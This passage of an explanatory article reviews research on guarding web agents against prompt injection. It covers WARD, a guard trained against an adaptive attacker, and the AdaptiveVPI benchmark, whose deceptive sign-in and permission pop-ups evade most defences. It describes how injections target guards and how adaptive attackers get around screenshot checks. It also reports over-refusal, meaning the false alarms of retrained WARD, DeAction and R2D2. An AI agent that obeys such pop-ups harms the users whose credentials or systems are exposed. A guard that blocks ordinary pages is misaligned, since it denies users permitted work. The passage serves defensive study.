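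These results are much better than those for Gemini 2.5, but the tests differ. They also measure a model's training together with its other protections, so they don't isolate the benefit of training against an attacker. The results also depend on the attacker's strength. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker that tries and combines techniques known to work, so it searches more narrowly than an attacker that can invent new ones.

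### Training a guard alongside its attacker

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate guard. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a small model that reads the user's task, a screenshot and the page's code, and flags any injections it finds. They first trained it on about 177,000 stored examples, roughly half of them harmless. They then added examples in which the injection targets the guard itself, for instance with an instruction to ignore suspicious content.

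The last stage trains the guard against an attacker that adapts to it:

1. The attacker writes an injection for a particular page, using a memory of what has worked and failed before.
2. A validator discards the injection if it is implausible or isn't a valid malicious instruction.
3. The guard examines the page. If it misses the injection, the example goes into the training set. Otherwise the attacker may try again, up to five times in all.
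4. Reinforcement learning trains the guard on the injections it missed. A correct verdict earns half the reward, and correctly locating the injection earns the rest.
5. The attacker starts again against the improved guard.

Cao and colleagues tested the finished guard, WARD, on websites left out of training and gave the same kind of attacker 10 attempts per case instead of 5. The attacker succeeded in 3.1% of cases against one size of the guard and 5.6% against the other. The researchers also tested WARD on PIArena, an outside test with a different attacker and text tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. Adaptive attacks there succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD, compared with 46% against Data Sentinel and 92% against two other defences.

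The gains therefore held against an attacker that was not used in WARD's training. But that attacker had only ten attempts. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800, and new attackers trained against defended Go programs needed far more computation before they started winning.

WARD also caused few false alarms. On ordinary web tasks, it flagged about 0.25% of steps, while an earlier guard of the same kind flagged 7–13%, depending on its size. WARD seemed to avoid the over-refusal that affected R2D2, at least until other researchers tested it on a different kind of attack.

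### Pop-ups that look legitimate

In November 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* introduced a test called AdaptiveVPI. Its pop-ups resemble everyday notices, such as a request to sign in again. They show no visible sign of the attacker's purpose, but their buttons lead to a page the attacker controls or start a harmful download. An attack counts as successful only if the agent types into a fake sign-in form, grants a permission or requests the file before the defence intervenes.

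The benchmark combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes, giving 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent, or 360 in total. Browser-use agents receive a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, while computer-use agents receive only the screenshot. Both use Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model.

The fixed attack uses the same pages against every defence. In the adaptive attack, a language model has up to 10 rounds to rewrite each pop-up's text and background, guided by how the defence and agent responded. The researchers then test the chosen page three more times. Here are some of the success rates, in percent:

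| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | – | 92.0 | – |
| WARD, 0.8B | 88.7 | 95.4 | 92.0 | 96.3 |
| WARD, 2B | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| Image classifier | 89.3 | 95.6 | 92.0 | 96.9 |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
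| Average of all defences tested | 81.4 | 91.99 | 78.2 | 91.87 |

Adapting the attack raised the average by about 11 percentage points across 11 defence configurations for browser-use agents, and by about 14 points across 10 configurations for computer-use agents, but most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages.

Adaptation made the biggest difference against SnapGuard, which examines screenshots. Nearly all of its alarms on the fixed pages came from a check of the image's visual complexity, which plain borders and sparse pages set off. SnapGuard was therefore mostly reacting to the layout, and it gave little protection once the attacker could change the background.

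The image classifier raised no alarms on the fixed pages, so the attacker had nothing to evade, yet adaptation still raised the success rate by 5 or 6 points. This increase probably came from rewritten pop-ups that were better at fooling the agent. An adaptive attack on an undefended agent would have helped to separate this effect from evasion.

### Why WARD failed

WARD was already failing before the attacker adapted. Both versions cut the attacker's success rate by at most 2.3 percentage points on AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages, although they cut it to zero on an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly state the malicious instruction.

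This looks like a failure of coverage. WARD had been trained against an adaptive attacker, but that attacker wrote malicious instructions into the page. The validator may have made the problem worse, because it discarded anything it didn't classify as a malicious injection, and that might have included a routine sign-in notice. Allowing the attacker more attempts during training would not have helped if the validator rejected attacks like this.

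The researchers then trained the larger WARD on their own attack pages. It now stopped every attack on the fixed pages but raised many more false alarms on harmless pop-ups. The next table gives both results in percent.

| | Browser-use, before | Browser-use, after | Computer-use, before | Computer-use, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, fixed pages | 87.0 | 0 | 91.5 | 0 |
| False alarms, harmless versions of the same pop-ups | 1.1 | 76.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 |
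| False alarms, harmless pop-ups from the older benchmark | 0 | 42.1 | 0 | 45.6 |

The retrained guard seems to have learned to treat pop-ups in general as suspicious, much as R2D2 learned to treat commands. The 0% is also weak evidence of robustness, because it was measured on the fixed pages used in the retraining and not with a new adaptive search.

Whether the retrained guard is the better choice depends on how common attacks are. If one successful attack does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the retrained guard is better for a browser-use agent only when more than about 0.9% of pop-ups are malicious, even assuming that it continues to stop every attack.

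Better training might reduce the false alarms, but a guard that receives only the screenshot can't distinguish a genuine sign-in notice from an exact copy. It needs other information, such as where the button leads or whether the click serves the user's task. DeAction checks each proposed action against the task. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 74.1% of the time, the lowest rate of any defence for browser-use agents. DeAction also raised alarms in 43 of 60 browser-use runs on pages that contained no attack.
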